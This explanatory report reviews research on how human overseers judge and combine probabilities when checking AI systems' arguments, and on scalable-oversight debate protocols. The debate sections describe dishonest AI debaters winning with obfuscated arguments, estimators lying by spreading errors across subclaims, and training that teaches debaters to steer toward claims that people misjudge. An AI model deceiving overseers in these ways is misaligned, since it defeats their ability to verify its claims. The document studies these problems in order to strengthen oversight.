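People might also misjudge conjunctions because they know too little about the separate events, or because they cannot hold all the numbers in mind. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested both explanations in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own mix of solid and striped marbles. The students then estimated the probabilities of single draws and of pairs of draws from different boxes.

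With more experience, the students became better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely. But they still overestimated the pairs' probabilities by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.18 before. They also continued to rate about half of the pairs as more likely than one of the two draws.

In the second experiment, 20 students could see their own estimates for the single draws while they judged the pairs, and 21 had to remember them.

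| | From memory | Estimates in view |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of a pair's probability | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between estimated and true probabilities | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Pairs rated above one of their parts | 58% | 41% |

The memory aid reduced the average overestimate by more than half, though the drop in the last row could be due to chance. It also split the 20 students who had it. In the final round, eight of them made the conjunction error in fewer than 10% of cases, and six made it in more than 90%. Those six were the most consistent of all, which suggests they were following a wrong rule rather than making random slips.

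Nilsson and colleagues found that a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the less likely event, described many students' answers well. For probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, this average is 0.82, but the correct answer is 0.72. Seeing the numbers helped students who tended to multiply, but those who averaged made the conjunction error more often with the numbers than without them.

A display that lists 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 side by side may therefore encourage some overseers to average them. Showing the running product as well (0.90, then 0.72, then 0.612) would be safer. Nilsson and colleagues did not test such a display.

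### Confidence beside each claim

An AI system's answer can come with one probability for the whole answer or one for each step. Giving each step its own probability should help the overseer find the doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several versions of such a display with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on four of them. Participants could follow the system's links or search the web before deciding.

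| Uncertainty shown for | Correct final answers | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people detectably more accurate. People who saw the uncertainty of each word agreed with the system more often. The step-by-step version was a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty. People who saw it were less sure of their own answers but also checked less. They clicked a link in 31.8% of cases and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty.

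Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Skipping those checks did not measurably reduce accuracy. But the uncertainty figures came from the same system as the answers, and such systems are often confident when they are wrong. An overseer who relies on those figures instead of checking has no independent evidence about whether a step is true.

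Other studies have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises lab studies in which highlighting by confidence helped people catch errors and marking uncertain words made them rely less on wrong answers. But marking uncertain words often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell when to rely on the system.

People may also misread the numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence percentages. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

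These readings lead to different calculations. If each of 20 independent statements has an 85% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 4%. An overseer who reads "85%" as the share of true statements cannot use it as the probability that the whole answer is true. A display should therefore show which claim each probability refers to.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, some of whom saw an answer with a sign of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. On a five-point scale, they rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. People hardly reacted to the difference, even though 30%, taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong.

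Another approach is to tell the overseer what to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that lists the most doubtful claims in a long answer and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used both this tool and, for comparison, a display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could check five items each time.

People finished in 22 minutes with the list, compared with 29 with the labels. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Several participants worried about missing errors that the tool had not marked, and one said of a sentence outside the list that "there is no way I would verify" it.

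These studies tested whether people trusted and checked AI answers. Participants were not asked to combine the probabilities of several claims, so the results don't show whether displaying a probability for each claim helps or hinders that calculation.

### Judging before seeing the AI's estimate

Overseers who see an AI system's estimate first may simply adopt it. Asking for their own estimate beforehand preserves any information they have that the system lacks. This matters most when several people review the same claim.

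Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, show how a single AI estimate can make many reviewers look more independent than they are. Suppose an AI system is right 85% of the time, each reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, and the system classifies an update as safe. For a reviewer who began at even odds, the odds that the update is safe are now 17 to 3. An unfavourable impression of the reviewer's own divides those odds by 7/3, which still leaves about 2.4 to 1 in favour.

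A rational reviewer will therefore approve the update regardless of their own impression, and so will everyone after them. If ten reviewers approve, the odds are still 17 to 3, because none of the approvals contains new information. A manager who counts them as independent would mistakenly calculate odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

Real people do not follow an AI system so completely. Lu and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people in groups of 11 took turns judging whether a news story was true, and each could see the earlier verdicts. Two-thirds of the groups also received a prediction from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. When people saw this prediction before forming an impression, it influenced their final verdict about as much as 6.1 earlier verdicts. When they formed an impression first, the prediction influenced them about as much as 3.5 earlier verdicts,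 and half as much as their own impression.

Judging first reduced the AI system's influence, but that did not help individuals in this experiment. People were right only about 51.5% of the time on their own, so they should have given the system far more weight. The benefit of judging first is that people's initial judgments remain on record, so an organisation can pool them without counting the AI system's prediction 11 times.

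Lu and colleagues also simulated giving each reviewer a prediction from a different AI system. When each system was right 85% of the time and reviewers varied in how much they trusted the systems, the group's final verdict was right 99% of the time instead of 85%. But the simulated systems made independent errors, which real AI systems seldom do.

People who have committed to an answer are also slow to give it up. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets on people who received AI advice. They adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Recording the person's estimate and the AI's, then combining them with a fixed rule, is one way to keep the independent judgement without this stubbornness.

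### People judge the evidence, a computer adds it up

The psychologist Ward Edwards proposed such a division of work in the 1960s. In his probabilistic information processing systems, people judged the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence at a time, and a computer then applied Bayes' rule. If an overseer starts at even odds and judges four independent findings to have likelihood ratios of 4, 3, 2 and 1/2, the computer multiplies them to get odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92.

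The design targets conservatism. In a study published in 1968, Edwards and colleagues used a simulated military crisis to compare it with three systems in which people combined the evidence in their heads. Where their system produced odds of 99 to 1, the best of the other three produced only about 4.5 to 1 from the same evidence. The difference is in the direction that conservatism predicts, but the crisis was invented, so nobody could check which figure was closer to the truth.

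In a further experiment, people judged the evidence less well when they could see the system's current odds. So an overseer who assesses an AI system's evidence piece by piece should probably not see the odds until the end.

Multiplying likelihood ratios still double-counts any shared evidence. Bayesian networks can avoid this. They are diagrams in which arrows show which claims directly affect others, and each claim's probabilities depend on the claims that point to it.

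The software argument and its test suite form a small network, with arrows from "the suite is reliable" to the three subclaims. The network needs only seven numbers, from which software can calculate probabilities that are hard to work out in one's head. Suppose the overseer discovers that the update breaks another program. The probability that the suite is unreliable then rises from 0.10 to 0.415, because such a failure is much more likely when the suite is unreliable (0.83, compared with 0.13). This lowers the probability that the update opens no security hole from 0.90 to about 0.74.

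The BARD project (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) developed a tool that helps intelligence analysts build such networks without knowing the mathematics. The tool guides them through the process, provides short courses and lets a group compare and revise its members' models. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Cruz and colleagues found that members of the public who used the tool solved complex probability problems better than people who had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. Those problems had known correct solutions, whereas people may disagree about which arrows to draw in a real safety argument. Building the network also takes time.

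### Learning the weights from past cases

A formula can also learn from experience how much weight to give each person and each AI system. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression for this. For a question with two possible answers, each judge's confidence counts as positive for one answer and negative for the other. The formula multiplies it by that judge's weight and adds up the results:

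log-odds = w₁ × confidence₁ + w₂ × confidence₂ + …

The weights are those that best predict the correct answers in past cases. This can correct for both too little trust and double counting, since the formula gives less weight to judges who are often wrong or who repeat what another judge has contributed. For example, suppose two systems start from 0.50, share half of their evidence, and each estimate 0.70. Giving each system's log-odds a weight of 0.75 produces the correct combined estimate, 0.78.

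Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on a task in which neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human judgement still improved every combination of models. When the researchers left out the confidence ratings and used only the choices, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

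According to Yáñez and colleagues, the method works if confident judges are more often right and if people and machines make different mistakes. They note that people have less to contribute as models improve, and today's models are far ahead of Llama 2. The method also needs past cases with known answers. An overseer may have thousands of these for routine software updates but none for a new kind of AI system.

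### A second person as tie-breaker

An organisation without past cases can use a simpler rule. In what Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, decides. This addresses people's failure to tell good AI advice from bad, because nobody has to evaluate any advice.

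Let h be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI system is right. If all errors are independent, the probability that the final answer is right is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the system are both right. The second covers cases where the system is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the system and the second person are right. With h = 0.70 and a = 0.80, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 0.83, which is better than people or the system alone.

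The procedure is a majority vote of three in which the third voter is consulted only if the first two disagree. The final answer differs from the AI system's only if both people disagree with it. If each person is right 70% of the time, the procedure beats the system alone only when the system is right less than 84.5% of the time. Above that, even two people who agree with each other are less reliable than the system.

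Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI help. In every dataset, the tie-breaker design was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person who receives AI advice ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
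|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

The bottom row shows that cases that misled the AI system often misled the second person as well, so their errors were not independent. With these rates, the tie-breaker design in the earlier example is right 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a person with AI advice. The design keeps most of its advantage over advice, but it is no longer better than the AI system alone, which is right 80% of the time.

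The design also lets more AI errors through. For every 100 cases, the table's figures imply about 7.8 more correct AI answers accepted and 4.3 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, giving people advice is the better choice. This may well be the case for an overseer whose main job is to catch rare but dangerous AI errors.

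The design also takes more staff time, since a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. The design does badly when people can hardly do the task. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better than this design.

The tie-breaker design produces a verdict rather than a probability. An overseer could use it to accept or reject each step of an argument, but errors would still accumulate. If each verdict has an independent 83% chance of being right, the chance that ten verdicts are all right is about 15%.

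### Exact answers from a wrong structure

A common objection to all such calculations is that they make a guess look like a measurement. An overseer who sees "0.612" may forget that the figure depends on the subclaims being independent and the list being complete. The studies of displays give this objection some support. People who saw a neat diagram of an AI system's reasoning checked less, and at least one chatbot user took a confidence figure as proof that the answer had been checked.

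One reply is that people who combine the numbers in their heads also rely on a structure, but nobody else can see it. Their arithmetic can add a larger error than the structure does. In the software argument, averaging gives 0.85, assuming independence gives 0.612, and allowing for the shared test suite gives 0.686. Avoiding averaging matters much more than choosing between the other two methods.

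A computer can also repeat the calculation with different structures, and showing the resulting range is more honest than showing one number to three decimal places. Adding the requirement that the update comes from its genuine publisher lowers 0.686 to about 0.65. All three calculated figures are below the threshold of 0.70, so the overseer can reject the update without deciding which structure is right. If the figures had fallen on both sides of the threshold, the overseer would know to find out more about how the subclaims are related.

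These replies fail if every structure the overseer considers leaves out the same link. In the example of ten papers that share a theory, treating them as independent made the risk look about fifty times too small, and correct arithmetic would not have revealed the error. An AI system that supplies both the probabilities and the structure could also choose a structure that favours its conclusion. It therefore makes sense to give the arithmetic to a computer and spend the overseer's time on the structure, preferably with help from someone other than the system whose argument is under review.

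### Matching remedies to errors

| Error | Remedy | Strength of evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting the base rate | Counts from a single group | Strong, though most people still fail without training | Needs a known base rate |
| Losing track of the subclaims' probabilities | Keep them in view | Moderate: one small experiment | Does not stop people from averaging |
| Averaging subclaims | Let a computer multiply | Certain mathematically, if the structure is right | Can hide a wrong structure |
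| Checking the wrong steps | Ranked list of doubtful claims | Moderate for speed, weak for accuracy | People overlook unmarked errors |
| Copying the AI's estimate | Record one's own estimate first | Moderate: order changed the AI's influence in one experiment | People stick to their first answer |
| Changing one's mind too little | People judge likelihood ratios, a computer applies Bayes' rule | Moderate, but the main trial had no correct answers | Double counts shared evidence |
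| Overlooking dependence | Bayesian network | Moderate: laboratory problems with known solutions | Takes time, and people may disagree about the links |
| Giving people or AI the wrong weight | Weights fitted to past cases | Moderate: two tasks with older AI models | Needs past cases with known answers |
| Rejecting correct AI advice | Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Fairly strong: ten datasets, but no live trial | Extra staff, and more AI errors get through |

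## Debate protocols in which people judge only single claims

A fixed rule can combine probabilities, but someone still has to supply and check them. Some debate protocols leave this work to two AI systems with opposing interests. One splits the argument into subclaims, the other estimates how probable they are, and a computer combines the estimates. The human judge only decides, at the end, whether one small claim is true.

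### Recursive debate and obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, the two sides keep narrowing their dispute to a smaller step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a change to a program, and another says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of shared code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

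The method works only if the critic can find the faulty step. When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they proved results for debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find that step, but real debaters often cannot. AISI notes that in early trials at OpenAI, dishonest human debaters could win with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to locate.

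The standard example is a number x of about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. Only one of these ten subclaims is false.

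Both debaters can run the fast test, so both know that one of the ten subclaims is false. Neither can tell which, because repeatedly finding the right range would mean factoring x, and no efficient way to do that is publicly known. The honest debater can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right, and the debate needs about 300 rounds to reach a single number. The person who judges that number will almost certainly find that it does not divide x, so the liar wins.

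An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters never have to write most of the argument.

### One round between a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate removes the critic's duty to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong. For the software update, a debate with one split would run as follows.

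1. The prover says whether the update is safe, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false answers.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the update is safe in that case.
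5. The prover gains or loses according to whether it named the right direction, and the estimator receives the opposite amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim to dispute. The estimator's probability for it is now the estimate at issue, and the prover again says in which direction it is wrong.
7. A person judges that subclaim, and their verdict takes the place of the random draw.

In a longer debate, the prover would split the chosen subclaim again, and the person would judge only the last claim.

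Suppose the prover says that the update is unsafe, and the estimator puts the probability that it is safe at 0.80. The prover says "too high". The estimator then treats the three subclaims as independent and gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. Their product implies that the probability that the update is safe is only 0.612.

| Result of the draw | Probability | Prover's payoff for "too high" |
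|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims true, so the update is safe | 0.612 | 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 |
| At least one false, so the update is unsafe | 0.388 | 0.80 − 0 = +0.80 |
| Average | | +0.188 |

The average payoff is the gap between the two estimates, 0.80 − 0.612, multiplied by a reward factor for the round. The estimator therefore loses when its probabilities are incoherent between one level of the argument and the next, much as an incoherent bettor loses money in a Dutch book. But the prover profits only on average, and only by predicting the direction of the error before it sees the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims.

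The prover might next say "too high" again, this time about the 0.80 estimate for the subclaim that the update breaks no other programs. The prover gains 0.80 if the person finds that the update does break another program, and loses 0.20 otherwise.

Because the estimator gives a joint distribution, the protocol doesn't have to assume that the subclaims are independent. Three subclaims have eight possible combinations of true and false. An estimator with information about the shared test suite could assign a higher probability to all three failing together, and its estimates would then imply 0.686 instead of 0.612. The human judge would not need to know about the suite.

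The joint distribution also defeats the false claim that x is prime. The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 0.90 probability of containing no factor, while being certain that exactly one of them contains one. These estimates imply a probability of 0 that x is prime, whereas ten independent estimates of 0.90 would imply 0.35. The prover now has to pick a range and say how the estimate is wrong. If it doesn't know which range contains the factor and says "too low", it gains 0.10 nine times out of ten and loses 0.90 the other time, for an average of zero.

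### Stability

The protocol can reject true arguments. Suppose the update is safe and the prover says so, but a dishonest estimator puts the probability at 0.40. When the prover splits the claim into three subclaims, the estimator says there is a 0.60 chance that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.80, and the probability that all three are true is still 0.40, so the estimates are coherent. The estimator has split one error of 0.60 into three errors of 0.20, and with 20 subclaims it could split the same error into 20 errors of 0.03.

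Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ (rho), to measure how much errors in a split's subclaims can affect the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, for every error rate ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors are related. When ρ is low, a low error rate in the subclaims ensures a low error rate in the conclusion.

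The main example is a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. For the claim to be false, at least 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong. If exactly 100 are wrong and they are chosen at random, each supporting study has only a 0.25 probability of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false. The claim's probability of error can therefore be four times that of each study, so ρ is 4.

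If a conclusion requires q subclaims and all of them are true, one wrong answer is enough to overturn it. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the conclusion is wrong with probability q × ε, so ρ is q. If the errors are small and independent, this probability is almost as high.

The same definition gives ρ for other kinds of argument.

| Rule for the conclusion | True answers | What would overturn it | ρ |
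|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 requirements must hold | All true | Any one wrong answer | 3 |
| All 20 requirements must hold | All true | Any one wrong answer | 20 |
| All 20 requirements must hold | One false | A wrong answer on the false one | 1 |
| Any one of 3 safeguards is enough | All work | Wrong answers on all 3 | 1 |
| Two of 3 audits must be favourable | All favourable | Any two wrong answers | 1.5 |
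| Most studies must agree | Two-thirds agree | Wrong answers on a quarter of those that agree | 4 |
| Most studies must agree | 50 of 99 agree | Any one wrong answer among the 50 | 50 |

An update that must meet a list of requirements is therefore much easier to prove unsafe than safe. Showing that it fails one requirement is enough to prove it unsafe, while a correct argument that it is safe becomes less stable with each requirement added to the list.

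Splitting a long chain in stages does not solve this. If the prover divides 16 requirements into two groups of eight and keeps halving the groups until each contains one requirement, ρ is only 2 at each of the four splits. But these factors multiply to 16, the same as for a single split into 16. Redundancy does help. In the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the prover to supply so many tests that the conclusion still holds if the estimator doubts any one of them. They also suggest leaving mathematical steps, which usually depend on every link in a chain, to software that checks formal proofs.

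### The guarantees and their price

The protocol increases the reward factor at each step so that the estimator gains nothing by lying, even when it spreads an error thinly. The factor is 1 for the human verdict and is divided by ρ for each step back towards the start. With one split and ρ = 3, the factors are 1/9 for the opening estimate, 1/3 for the split and 1 for the verdict.

The estimator that put a safe update at 0.40 gains 0.60 × 1/9, or about 0.07, on the opening estimate, because the prover's reward at that stage depends on how closely the estimator agrees with it. The estimator breaks even on the split, then loses 0.20 when the prover says "too low" about any subclaim and the person confirms that subclaim. If all the factors were 1, it would gain 0.60 and lose only 0.20, so lying would increase its reward. Lying would also increase its reward if the prover used 20 subclaims but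 the factors were still set for ρ = 3, since the estimator would gain 0.07 and lose 0.03.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d rounds of splitting.

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its splits are ρ-stable. Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover there is an estimator, built from a limited number of calls to that prover, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small allowance. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument can fail to win acceptance for a true conclusion but cannot win it for false ones.

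With one split and ρ = 3, a prover that is always right earns at least 0.111 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time can be limited to about 0.089. Trainers could use this gap to reward correct answers. But with 20 requirements, the two figures fall to 0.0025 and 0.0020, and the gap shrinks further with each round.

The bound on the estimator's size also rises very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in a split. The estimator has to represent 2^q combinations, and the bound grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), so going from three subclaims to ten multiplies it by about seven million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant.

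These results hold on average over many questions, and only when the estimator has adapted to the prover's strategy, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular update. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It starts from equal probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. In practice, nobody could make these corrections without already knowing the truth.

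Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) released the first version of the theory in June 2025 with an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability by changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler protocol that uses no probability estimates. The prover labels each subclaim true or false. Its opponent calculates ρ for these labels, and the prover loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the rule for the conclusion, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

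If the prover's conclusion is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting a false answer. In the drug example, that chance is one in four, so 11 separate picks would have about a 96% chance of finding a false answer, whether there are 600 studies or 6,000. With three levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 64.

This protocol guarantees more than prover-estimator debate, because honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. But it handles the same class of arguments, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions about how people judge. With d levels of splitting, any method that can only ask people questions and read their answers needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ^d. For a chain in which every step must be true, this is no better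 than checking all the steps, so long chains are hard for debate in general.

Both protocols also take as given the rule for drawing the conclusion from the subclaims. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims settle the original claim. If the prover leaves out the requirement that the update comes from its genuine publisher, the conclusion can be false even when the estimator is right about every subclaim.

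### When people misjudge the last claim

These protocols depend on the human verdict at the end. Suppose people wrongly reject true claims of a certain kind 30% of the time. An estimator that gives such a claim a probability of 0.99 will lose an average of 0.29 to a prover that says "too high". Training would then teach the estimator to predict the verdict instead of the truth, and the prover to steer debates towards claims that people get wrong.

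Stability only weakly limits how far occasional errors can spread. If people would misjudge each final claim with a probability of 1%, then after three levels of splitting with ρ = 4, the probability that the original conclusion comes out wrong could be as high as 64%. Repeating the question removes random errors, but not a bias that most people share.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a way to tolerate such biases. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking the argument may then overrule the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 questions, that debater may change up to 100 answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, an argument wins only if it would survive every such set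 of changes.

Irving pointed out that the fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet. But trained debaters could concentrate on a strange kind of question that makes up 0.5% of those questions and that people might always get wrong.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgements against, and doubted that many arguments would survive. Suppose the human judge were replaced by a perfect one that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop running. A debate about one program would need answers about only that program and a few related ones. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, so the attacker could change every relevant answer, and the honest side would lose unless it could prove its case without the judge.

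One reply was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by taking more time and using more expertise, and comparing these with their quick answers gives some idea of how often the quick ones are wrong. Another was to raise ε until the AI systems stop making useful progress and then lower it a little. The tolerance would then depend on what still allows useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people err.

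Experiments suggest that the errors could be frequent and shared. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can check an AI system they know is usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read an argument for each answer were right 73%.

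The main experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave final probabilities. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were correct. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

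| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average first probability for the correct answer | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Average final probability for the correct answer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Final answers correct | 73% | 74% |

The probabilities in the table are averages taken in log-odds and converted back to probabilities. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Despite hours of research, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4.

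When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI system and took this as confirmation. Domain experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

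Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. If research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one, a fruitless search should raise a probability of 0.75 to about 0.81. But over many wrong answers, people who weighed their research correctly would lose confidence on average, because the searches that exposed an error would lower their confidence more than the fruitless ones raised it. The participants instead gained confidence in wrong answers. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and those may have been unusually misleading.

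Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known study in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5 versus 5.6). This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That strategy works while people know things the model does not, but it gives no protection against a more capable system.

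The last claim in a recursive debate should be much easier to judge than a question about surgery, so the experiments do not show that people would fail at judging it. They show that it is risky to tell judges which side the AI system favours. They also suggest testing whether a protocol does better than simply accepting the system's answer, which is a demanding standard.

### Human judges in debate experiments

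Experiments with actual debates have been more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those in the debate groups then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and answered again. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

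| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, assigned to argue for either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with a vote among several judges weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised people's accuracy, while the single adviser raised only their confidence. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

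Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. In the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judges were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. The scale did not ask for probabilities, but someone who gives a rating that high presumably expects to be right more than three times in four. A fixed rule that treated these ratings as probabilities would probably give them too much weight. Only 27.6% of judgements had a rating of at least 85, so an organisation that relied only on these would need another way to settle the rest.

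*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used a similar design for disputed claims about COVID-19. It recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views and measured their accuracy and calibration. People again did better with debate than with a single adviser, though Carro and colleagues report a larger improvement in their study, where people started from a lower level.

Accuracy of 58% or even 65% would be far too low for a final verdict on which a whole safety argument depended. These judges had a harder task than the protocols intend, because they decided an unfamiliar question after one short exchange, and nobody had reduced the question to something they could check. But these studies measured only whether people picked the right statement. Recchia and colleagues observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments do this and rarely check whether judges who reject an argument have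 found its real flaw. This matters a great deal in recursive debate, because a judge who rejects the right claim for the wrong reason may accept a false one next time.

None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate. In its research agenda, AISI said that nobody had tested the protocol. It asked for a trial with human participants and for experiments on whether small changes in people's answers lead to large changes in the outcome. Guan and Hou (2026) have since published the first test, *When Debate Fails*, but it used only AI systems. They trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages, and used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the human judge.

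The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not become reliably better calibrated, even though the training directly penalized their squared error. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 0.50.

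Guan and Hou think the main cause is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. Their experiment cannot distinguish this cause from the weakness of the models, which had between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. They also kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. There still appears to be no trial in which people judge the final claims.
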